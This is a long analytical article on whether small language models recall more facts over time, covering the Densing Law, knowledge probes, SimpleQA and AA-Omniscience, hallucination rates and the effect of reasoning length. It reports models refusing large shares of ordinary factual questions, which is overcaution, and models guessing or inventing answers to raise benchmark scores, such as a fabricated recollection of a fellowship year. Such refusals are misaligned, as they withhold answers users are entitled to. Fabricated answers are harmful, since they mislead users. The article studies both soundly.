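Small language models have improved quickly since 2023, and many match much larger models from a year or two earlier on exams, mathematics and programming. But the evidence so far indicates that recall of rare facts at a given size has barely changed, so parameter count is still a useful guide to how much factual knowledge a model has.

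### The Densing Law

*Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measures capability per parameter by comparing models with a reference family. A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. Its capability density is its effective size divided by actual size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

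To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve for how their loss on test answers fell as parameters and training text increased. Most of these models did no better than random guessing, so the researchers used larger, fully trained models to relate loss to test score. Reversing both steps gives, for any score, the size of the reference model that would reach it after training on 1 trillion tokens.

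They applied the method to 29 open base models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 from February 2023. The tests were MMLU, the BBH logic and language puzzles, the MATH competition problems, and two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The highest density that any model had reached by a given date followed

ln(density) = At + B

where t is time in days and A is about 0.0073. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073, or 95 days. Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, while two models from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, reached about 3. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* (2025) describes the published version of the study, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density grows about elevenfold in a year, and a model with 6.5 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion from the year before.

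Reasoning training can't explain this trend, because all the models were base models. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of it to more and better pretraining data. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. The reference models were all trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained for longer counts as denser. The researchers also warn that some developers put exam-style material into pretraining, which can inflate scores.

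The Densing Law is weak evidence that newer models hold more facts per parameter. Of the benchmarks it uses, only MMLU is mainly a knowledge test, and few of its questions cover rare facts. The trend line also tracks the models that set new density records, so a typical model may have improved more slowly.

### Room for more facts

The amount of factual knowledge stored per parameter cannot keep doubling for long, because each parameter has limited memory. Suppose a model already stores 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, as in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, and each parameter takes up 8 bits of memory. After two doublings, which would take seven months at the Densing Law's rate, facts would fill all of the model's memory and leave no room for grammar or reasoning.

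But real models may hold far fewer facts than that limit allows, as BLOOM apparently did. A newer model of the same size could have learned more facts from better text or longer training, so we can't tell from the limit alone whether recall has improved.

### Questions sorted by obscurity

Li, chief scientist of the startup Pine AI, built the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure this, a set of 1,400 short questions whose answers a model can't work out from other facts. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly the easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, 345 ask about computer scientists, and Li added 97 by hand or from earlier versions.

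Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six "landmark" models of increasing size. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and to the seventh tier if none does. The last column below shows how many points accuracy on each tier rises with a tenfold increase in parameters, across the open models Li tested:

| Tier | Example | Landmark | Gain per tenfold increase |
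|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 |
| 3 | Year of the Battle of Hastings | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | 7.7 |
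| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | none | 2.2 |

The easiest tier gains little because even small models answer most of its questions correctly, and the hardest tier gains little because even large models answer few correctly. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier accuracies, with wrong answers and refusals counted as zero. When a question is about a computer scientist, the model must give the person's field and supporting evidence, such as a paper or an employer, to get full credit. It gets half a point for the field alone.

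### From score to size

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 log₁₀ N

A is the score as a fraction and N is the number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds 15.9 points, and the line accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). Solving for N gives a way to estimate the size of a model whose developer keeps it secret:

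N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.67, and the estimate is about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters. The 90% prediction band runs from 1.5 trillion to 15 trillion, a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The band is wide because a factor of 3.2 in size corresponds to a score difference of only eight points, and models of equal size often differ by several points.

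To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line and estimated the missing model's size. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 86% of estimates were within a factor of three. Some were much worse, such as about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B and about 18 billion for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion.

Estimates for the largest commercial models are less reliable still, because very few of the open models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more. They also depend heavily on the scoring rule. The first version of the study put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found that the study's code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models most, because they often guessed and lost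 points for wrong answers. Raising their scores flattened the line, so the same high score gave a larger size estimate.

After removing this floor and 131 ambiguous or incorrect questions, Sturgeon and Chan got an estimate of 1.5 trillion parameters. They see the drop as a sign that the method is unreliable and don't claim that 1.5 trillion is the true size. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, then revised the study by removing the penalty for wrong answers and 89 ambiguous questions, which produced the 4.7 trillion figure.

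The probes are more useful for comparing total and active parameters. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%. Part of this gap is an artefact, because most of the models had between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R². In the first version of the data, using active parameters made the typical error in estimated size only 13% larger. Even so, Sturgeon and Chan found that a mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalled about as much as a dense model of that size, rather than as little as a dense model with 37 billion. This agrees with the phone-book experiments by Jelassi and colleagues.

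### Gains at a fixed size

To test whether newer models know more for their size, Li added release dates to the calculation. The sample was 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

A = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

β₂ is the monthly change in score for models of the same size. In this sample a doubling of parameters was worth about 4.5 points. If effective size for facts doubled every 3.5 months, as the Densing Law would imply, scores at a fixed size should therefore have risen by 1.29 points a month. The actual rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Over the whole period, that is about 4 points instead of 42.

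This is strong evidence against a doubling every few months, but it doesn't rule out slower progress. At 0.13 points a month, effective size would double in about three years. At the top of the interval, it would double in about 14 months, which would be fast by most standards. The interval also includes a slight decline.

Li made the same calculation for other tests with scores that developers had published for open models:

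| Test | Models | R² with size alone | Change at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | +0.58 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.90 | +0.03 |
| Li's probes | 93 | 0.91 | +0.09 |

For models of a fixed size, scores have risen faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter model would gain about 24 points on GPQA Diamond in a year but hardly any on SimpleQA. These scores include the effects of post-training, so reasoning training probably explains much of the rise on GPQA. MMLU's rate of improvement may be too low because the best models had little room left to improve. The SimpleQA result matters most because it comes from a different set of factual questions, but it is based on only ten models, too few to rule out a moderate trend.

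### Choosing questions with models of known size

Li used models ordered by size to select the questions, so some link between size and score is inevitable. The smallest landmark model should get only the first of the seven tiers right, for a score of 14%, and the fifth should get five tiers right, for 71%. That 57-point rise over a 2,000-fold increase in parameters works out to about 17 points per tenfold increase, close to the 15.9 that Li measured. The slope is therefore largely a product of how Li built the test, and the real finding is that dozens of models from other developers lie close to the same line.

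Li also discarded questions that a smaller landmark model answered correctly and a larger one missed, about 15% of the candidates, reasoning that such questions usually have ambiguous answers. But a smaller model could also know a fact that a larger one missed because its training text covered the subject better. Removing those questions would make size look more important than it is and could hide gains from better data.

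Li acknowledges the circularity. Five of the six landmarks were also among the 93 models used to fit the line, but the fit was almost as good when he predicted each model's score from the others (R² = 0.907). Sturgeon and Chan dropped the open landmarks and still found almost no change over time. Both checks address the landmarks' own scores, but they still use the questions chosen using the landmarks. SimpleQA is a better check on the choice of questions, since nobody used Li's landmarks to choose its questions.

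### Refusals

A model that knows an answer but declines to give it gets the same score as one that doesn't know. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% on the probes, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Anthropic is unlikely to have removed that much knowledge between versions, so most of the drop probably comes from caution. Li therefore treats the size estimates for cautious models as lower bounds.

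If open models have also become more cautious, refusals could hide a real gain in knowledge. Comparing the two versions of the study partly tests this, because they scored refusals differently. The first version took away a point for each wrong answer, which helps models that refuse instead of guessing, while the second scored refusals and wrong answers the same. Across 96 models, the first version found a change of −0.10 points a month, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.08. The result was close to zero under both scoring methods.

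A more direct check would be to make every model guess, as Epoch AI now does on SimpleQA Verified. When asking about computer scientists, Li instead tells the model to say so if it doesn't know the person.

### Training text

The calculation includes only size and date, not the amount or quality of each model's training text, which makes the flat trend harder to interpret. Developers have trained newer models on far more text, so some improvement at a fixed size would not have been surprising.

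The flat trend has several possible explanations. The extra text may have repeated common facts or consisted largely of code, mathematics and exercises, none of which would help a model recall something as obscure as the founding year of a small museum. Losses elsewhere, for example in post-training, could also have cancelled out gains from better text. One reader of Sturgeon and Chan's post doubted that developers would find it worthwhile to pretrain on very obscure facts, and expected synthetic data and reinforcement learning to take up more of training. If so, the trend could reflect what developers chose to teach their models rather than the most the models could hold.

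Li leans towards the view that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can store. In his account, some parameters store facts, while others handle language and skills such as reasoning, and better training methods mainly make the second group more efficient. But he also says that this could free parameters for facts, which should somewhat improve recall in models of the same size.

Differences between models of the same size also suggest that training matters. Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024, recalled as much as Li's line predicts for a model more than three times its size, and many newer models did worse for their size. The results of *Cram Less to Fit More*, which studied removing training data, support this too. Average recall for a given model size has not risen much over time, but a developer who chose data for factual recall might still beat that average by a wide margin.

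Li's data on individual facts also show how much recall depends on the training text. He measured the prominence of places and institutions by how many language editions of Wikipedia covered them, and compared questions about their names with questions about their founding or opening years. For obscure subjects, with one to five editions, models got 30% of the names and 26% of the years right. For prominent ones, with 16 or more, they got 73% of the names but only 47% of the years. Li explains that almost every text about a famous bridge gives its name, but few mention when it opened. Models also did better on the founding years of journals than the journals' prominence would suggest, and worse on the founding years of towns.

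### An independent re-analysis

Li is the study's only author, and he says that he and his AI agents produced the first version in about four days without outside review. Sturgeon and Chan reproduced the study from his code and tried to make the flat trend disappear. They allowed for differences between 22 developers and then between 33 model families, left out the versions that generate reasoning before answering, and scored the tests with and without the floor. The change at a fixed model size always stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero, whereas the Densing Law predicted 1.17 for that version of the data.

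They conclude that open models of a given size did not get better at recalling facts about rare subjects between 2023 and April 2026. But they reject Li's claim to have "falsified" the Densing Law, because the law's creators never meant it to cover factual recall. They also doubt the law, partly because developers may simply have used more compute to train small models.

Their checks used Li's own questions, which cover a narrow range. Of the 600 in the three hardest tiers, 259 ask about computer scientists and the rest come from Wikidata. A stronger test would use new questions on other subjects and compare models whose training data is public.

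### Size and hallucination in AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests professional knowledge rather than knowledge of scholars and founding years. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy on it clearly rose with parameter count among open-weight models. This supports the importance of size, but they did not separate the effect of size from that of release date, so their results can't confirm that recall at a given size has stayed flat over time.

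Larger models did not reliably have lower hallucination rates, measured as a share of the questions they didn't answer correctly. Learning more facts reduces the number of questions a model can't answer, but it doesn't teach the model to abstain on the ones it still can't answer.

A model can therefore do well on the Omniscience Index without knowing much. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answered 16% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions and had an index of about −6. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting answered 39% correctly but had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% and had a lower index, about −10. Two small open models from Nvidia, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, also had a higher index than some larger models.

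The same split between accuracy and hallucination rate appears among newer models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

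## How fast have scores on short factual questions risen?

Scores on short factual questions rose slowly for most leading models in 2024 and the first half of 2025, then much faster from late 2025. SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and AA-Omniscience each cover part of that period. Their questions, graders and prompts differ, so their scores can't be combined into a single trend.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people to write SimpleQA's questions while browsing the web. Each question needed a single answer that would not change over time. For example, writers had to ask which city Barack and Michelle Obama met in, rather than where they met, because "at a law firm" would also be correct. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers agreed.

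The writers could also keep a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was incorrect. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right, a question still has a 59% chance of passing this filter (1 − 0.8⁴), so SimpleQA includes facts that GPT-4 recalled unreliably as well as facts it couldn't recall. Anthropic's Claude models also scored poorly, so the filter didn't make the test hard only for OpenAI's models.

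Most of the facts in SimpleQA are obscure but easy to find, since Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) estimates that about 3% of the questions are faulty, for example because reputable websites disagree on the answer. A model that knew every true answer would therefore score about 97%.

| Model | Released | SimpleQA F-score |
|---|---|---|
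| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 38.4 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 50.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.5 |

OpenAI's main models gained only 12 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% in February 2025, and no later model in the table matched it. The first three scores in the table come from Wei and colleagues and the last three from Haas and colleagues, who used a different grading model. Both groups got 38.4% for GPT-4o, so the change of grader probably made little difference.

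### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues found that SimpleQA was repetitive as well as partly wrong. It had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, for instance. They removed questions in several steps:

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| One question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
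| Remove questions whose source pages restrict AI companies' use of them | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The researchers removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because sources conflicted, far more than OpenAI's estimate of 3% would suggest. Part of the reason may be that they had already favoured hard questions. When several questions were similar, they tried to keep one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed, which would also favour questions with wrong answer keys, since well-informed models miss those.

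The corrections made the test easier, but the preference for hard questions offset this, so the average score of 13 models hardly changed. GPT-4o, however, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original. The questions were chosen partly based on its mistakes, so comparing later models with GPT-4o on this version somewhat exaggerates their progress.

The new grading instructions also closed a loophole by counting a response that lists several candidates as an attempt only if it settles on one of them. For numerical answers, the key gives an acceptable range. For example, it accepts 8,199 to 8,365 for the number of United Nations volunteers who served in 2019, which was 8,282.

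Google reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the 55.3% that Haas and colleagues measured, and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which it released in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro therefore made 39% fewer errors than its predecessor, about the same reduction as from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 on the original test.

### AA-Omniscience

A program wrote the questions for AA-Omniscience from textbooks, official documentation and other authoritative sources. It then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous, too easy or dependent on the wording of one source. In one case, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues also made sure the questions were difficult enough by testing them on models from several companies.

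One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. The index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, so partly correct and withheld answers don't affect it. A model that withheld every answer would score 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

The highest accuracy on version 1 rose by 28 points in ten months:

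| Leaderboard date | Highest accuracy, version 1 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% | Grok 4 and GPT-5 |
| April 2026 | 57% | GPT-5.5 |
| August 2026 | 65% | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | 67% | Claude Fable 5.1 |

Most of the increase between November and April came from Gemini 3 Pro, which was released within days of the first results and is listed at 56% on the April leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues. GPT-5.5 added only one point.

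Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 in October 2026, after removing questions that had become too easy. It lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 68% on this version. The same model scored 67% on version 1 in September, so the extra point reflects the change of questions and possibly chance rather than progress.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched to a newer grading model for AA-Omniscience and two other tests in August 2026, which raised scores slightly. Most models moved by less than a point on the company's combined index. The switch could account for only a little of the eight-point rise between April and August.

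### Why models guess

All these accuracy figures depend on how willing a model is to answer, because a guess can raise accuracy but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that developers who optimise their models for such tests encourage guessing.

SimpleQA's F-score reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a the share attempted, the harmonic mean of c and c/a simplifies to

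F = 2c / (1 + a)

A guess with probability q of being right adds an expected 2q to the F-score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, so it raises the expected score whenever q is greater than F/2. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever its answer has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest a fixed penalty for wrong answers instead.

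Kalai and colleagues go further and propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. To make a model answer only when its confidence is above t, the instructions would set a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a mistake, which is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. This would specify how cautious a model should be, and a single model with accurate confidence estimates could do best at every threshold.

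Scoring rules are only part of the explanation, though. Claude Opus 4 declined to answer 64.5% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, although Anthropic's models are evaluated on the same public tests as other developers' models. Developers can evidently train models to abstain even when abstaining lowers their scores.

### Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

Claude Opus 4's refusals make its score hard to interpret. It answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5, but each model was right on about 54% of the questions it attempted. If Claude Opus 4 had guessed on the rest, its overall accuracy would have been about 26% if 10% of those guesses were right, and about 39% if 30% were. The published scores don't show how many would have been right.

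Epoch AI changed its prompt in August 2026 to reduce abstentions, which had averaged 15%. It tested nine instructions, and the question with no instruction, on 12 models using all 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified. It chose the "guessing game" wording, which almost eliminated abstentions.

The new prompt could have raised average accuracy by at most about 15 points, if every extra guess was right. If one in five was right, the gain would be about three points. The possible change varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had declined to answer 64% of the questions, so its score could have changed far more than that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had rarely declined any. Epoch AI retired its earlier scores, and the new ones form a separate series.

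AA-Omniscience still encourages abstention, but its index makes it possible to work out how many answers were wrong. Subtracting the index from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers, and whatever remains was withheld or partly correct. The GPT-5 figures below come from its accuracy and hallucination rate instead, and those for Gemini 4 Carbon from its index and hallucination rate:

| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or partly correct |
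|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Claude Fable 5 left about as many questions unanswered as GPT-5 and gave fewer than half as many wrong answers, so more guessing cannot explain its higher score. Even if GPT-5 had correctly answered every question it left unanswered, it would have scored only about 51%.

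The two newest models are harder to compare. Claude Fable 5.1 has higher accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon left far more questions unanswered. If Gemini had guessed on those and got about a quarter right, it would have matched Claude's accuracy. Gemini has the higher index, 54 against 46, because it gave far fewer wrong answers.

As with Claude Haiku 4.5, a low hallucination rate need not mean that a model knows much. On the August leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues list the lowest rate for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. It hallucinated on 1% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

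Reasoning training can also change how often a model attempts an answer more than how often it answers correctly. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of questions correctly and o1-mini 8.1%, but o1-mini declined far more questions, so it answered only 63.4% wrongly, compared with 90.5% for GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that reasoning may help a model recognise what it doesn't know.

### Facts that appear only once

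Kalai and colleagues also give a reason why some errors would remain after pretraining even if the training text contained no mistakes. Suppose the text states people's birthdays a billion times, and 20% of those statements are about someone whose birthday appears only once. A method due to Alan Turing uses this share, called the singleton rate, to estimate the chance that another such statement would be about someone whose birthday is not in the text.

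If a birthday is missing, the model can only guess among 365 dates. A base model learns to imitate its training text, which usually gives a date, so it gives one too and is almost always wrong. The resulting lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text, and is usually small after pretraining. If s is 20% and N is a billion, the second and third terms are about half a percentage point each, so the model would err at least 19% of the time, less δ.

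The formula allows for models learning a fact they see once, and a large model may well memorise the birthdays that appear once. The number of these birthdays matters because it indicates how many others are missing from the text, and a model can't store a fact that was never there, however many parameters it has. The limit applies only to base models that imitate their training text closely. Post-training can teach a model to say "I don't know" instead.

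Gaps in the pretraining data probably explain few of the errors on SimpleQA, since most of the answers are on Wikipedia, which developers routinely include. They could explain more of the errors on AA-Omniscience, which draws on specialised sources.

### Contamination

SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, so a model could learn them directly. Even at 30 bits per answer, the 1,000 answers in SimpleQA Verified total 30,000 bits, which would fit in about 15,000 parameters at 2 bits each. A small model contaminated with the answers could therefore score as well as a much larger one. Epoch AI suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct is contaminated on this test, so its score is poor evidence of what the model knows in general.

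Artificial Analysis has published only some of the AA-Omniscience questions, which makes it possible to check whether developers trained models on them. Models trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Across 86 models on version 1.1, the index was on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence against widespread leakage of the public questions, although an average could hide one or two contaminated models. The comparison also can't show whether developers trained on more documents of the kind the questions came from, which would teach models real facts but might favour the subjects in the test.

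### Compared with reasoning tests

Whether this progress was slow depends on the comparison. Grok 4, which shared the top AA-Omniscience score in November 2025, came out in July 2025. That same month, Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model at launch solved about 5% of them. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026.

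| Test | Period | Start | End | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (F-score, GPT-4o to GPT-5) | May 2024 – August 2025 | 38.4 | 50.5 | 20% |
| AIME 2024 (GPT-4o to o3-mini) | May 2024 – January 2025 | 9.3% | 87.3% | 86% |
| AA-Omniscience version 1 (best model) | July 2025 – September 2026 | 39% | 67% | 46% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (best model) | July 2025 – September 2026 | about 5% | 97.6% | about 97% |

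Factual recall improved less than mathematics in both periods. The two factual series started at nearly the same level, but the share of errors eliminated was more than twice as large in the second, over about the same time. "Slow" therefore fits 2024 and early 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, better than it fits 2026, when progress was slow only compared with mathematics.

These comparisons are rough. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, and FrontierMath's two scores don't come from exactly the same questions because the test was revised. Scores on some tests that require reasoning have also risen at a rate closer to AA-Omniscience's. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, reports a gain of 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, which mixes recall and reasoning.

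### Explaining the rise since late 2025

Greater model size is the most plausible explanation for the rise, but developers have published little that could confirm it. When they launched AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size and pretraining compute. Elon Musk, whose company xAI developed the model, had said that it had 3 trillion parameters. Their suggestion covered only one score, from before most of the rise. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed the sizes of the models that later took the lead. Li's estimate of GPT-5.5's size can't confirm the explanation either, because he inferred it from how many facts the model recalled.

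Knowledge of newer events could explain at most about two points of the rise in scores, because fewer than 2% of the questions in the original AA-Omniscience set depend on information that first became public in 2025. But newer models may have learned older facts from better or more specialised text.

Part of the gain could come from how the test makers chose questions. They filtered questions using models available in 2025, so some were included because those particular models happened to miss them. A new model with the same amount of knowledge but different gaps would score somewhat higher. Jackson and colleagues have not published the size of this effect.

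The models that set the records on version 1 also reason before answering, so their scores depend on both the facts they learned in pretraining and how much, if at all, reasoning helps them recall those facts. Separating these effects requires testing the same model with and without reasoning.

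## Does thinking longer help a model recall facts?

Switching thinking on usually helps a model recall facts, but making it think for longer usually doesn't. One study found that thinking let models produce correct answers that they almost never gave without it. Another found that extra thinking rarely raised accuracy on knowledge tests and often produced more wrong answers. Both studies compared each model with itself, so differences in pretraining can't explain the results.

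### Longer thinking

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of closed-book questions: 800 from SimpleQA; 600 from FACTS Parametric, which covers facts of wide interest; and 824 from FRAMES, which requires combining facts, such as the year Picasso died and the Pink Floyd album that came out that year.

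The researchers controlled the length of thinking with an effort setting in some models and a token budget in others. For open models such as Qwen3, they inserted the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking, which made it continue.

For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently with longer thinking. o4-mini used over eight times as many thinking tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but scored about the same on all three tests. Claude Sonnet 4 nearly tripled its thinking and gained less than two points. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, gained three to five points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but no more at high effort.

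Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the clearest exceptions. Both gained more than six points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut them off mid-reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

Wrong answers often became more common with longer thinking, rising as a share of all SimpleQA questions by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. Of gpt-oss-20b's new errors, 95% were on questions it had left unanswered at low effort. Grok-3 mini's wrong answers fell by 4.4 points, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped answering wrongly, it abstained instead. Longer thinking therefore mostly changed how willing these models were to answer.

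The prompt probably made this easier, because it told most of the models to answer only if they were sure. When Zhao and colleagues removed that instruction in a smaller test on SimpleQA, the models gave far more wrong answers, but thinking longer still didn't consistently improve accuracy.

One question is when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, a scientific society for AI. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several possible years and answered that it didn't know. At high effort, it suggested 2005, wrote that it recalled seeing his name on that year's list, and answered 2005. The correct year is 1993.

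Zhao and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that wrong answers to SimpleQA questions first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's thinking at low effort, but 17% at high effort. This evidence is weak, because the thinking was more than eight times as long at high effort, so the wrong answers appeared after more tokens than at low effort.

Longer thinking doesn't always make a model more likely to answer. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about things that don't exist. Reasoning models invented answers more often than other models, but gpt-oss-20b invented them less often at medium effort than at low effort. The comparison between effort levels is less reliable because gpt-oss-20b often exceeded the token limit at the higher settings.

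### The information bound

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why longer thinking has limited value for recall. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays. For a given question, let A be the correct answer, which is equally likely to be any of m possibilities. Let M be the trained model, T the text it generates while thinking, and R its final answer. Without tools, these form a chain:

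A → M → T → R

The fact can affect the model only through training. The model then generates the thinking, and the final answer depends on the question and that thinking. A result called the data processing inequality holds that information about A can't increase along such a chain:

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I(X; Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, or how many bits knowing one reveals about the other. The final answer therefore can't contain more information about the fact than the parameters do, however long the model thinks. Another result, Fano's inequality, turns this into a limit on accuracy:

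accuracy ≤ (I(A; M) + 1) / log₂ m

For a museum that could have opened in any of 500 years, log₂ m is about 9. If the parameters hold no information about the year, accuracy can't exceed about 11%. This limit is loose, since random guessing would be right only 0.2% of the time. With 3 bits of information the limit rises to about 45%, and with 8 bits it reaches 100%.

The same argument applies to generating many answers and taking the most common one, because every answer comes from the same parameters. When Zhao and colleagues tried this with up to 15 answers per question, accuracy barely changed for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained the most on SimpleQA, about four points.

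However, the bound applies to what the parameters contain, and the model may not be able to produce all of that immediately. Working through a long multiplication helps a great deal, even though it adds no information because the answer follows entirely from the question. Extracting a stored fact may also take some computation. Zhao and colleagues accept this and distinguish "information-limited" questions, where the model has too little information, from "compute-limited" ones, where it has enough but fails to use it.

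They illustrate the difference with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions about obscure, interlinked facts. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points. With search, more thinking raised accuracy from 41% to 53%. These results fit their account, but they don't measure how much knowledge GPT-5 mini's parameters contained. Without search, accuracy could have stayed flat because the facts were missing or because longer thinking failed to retrieve stored facts.

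### Thinking on and off

All the settings in the main experiment by Zhao and colleagues involved some thinking. In an appendix, they also compared six models with thinking switched off and on, using a low setting for the models that had one. These are the SimpleQA results, as shares of all questions:

| Model | Correct, thinking off | Correct, thinking on | Wrong, thinking off | Wrong, thinking on |
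|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
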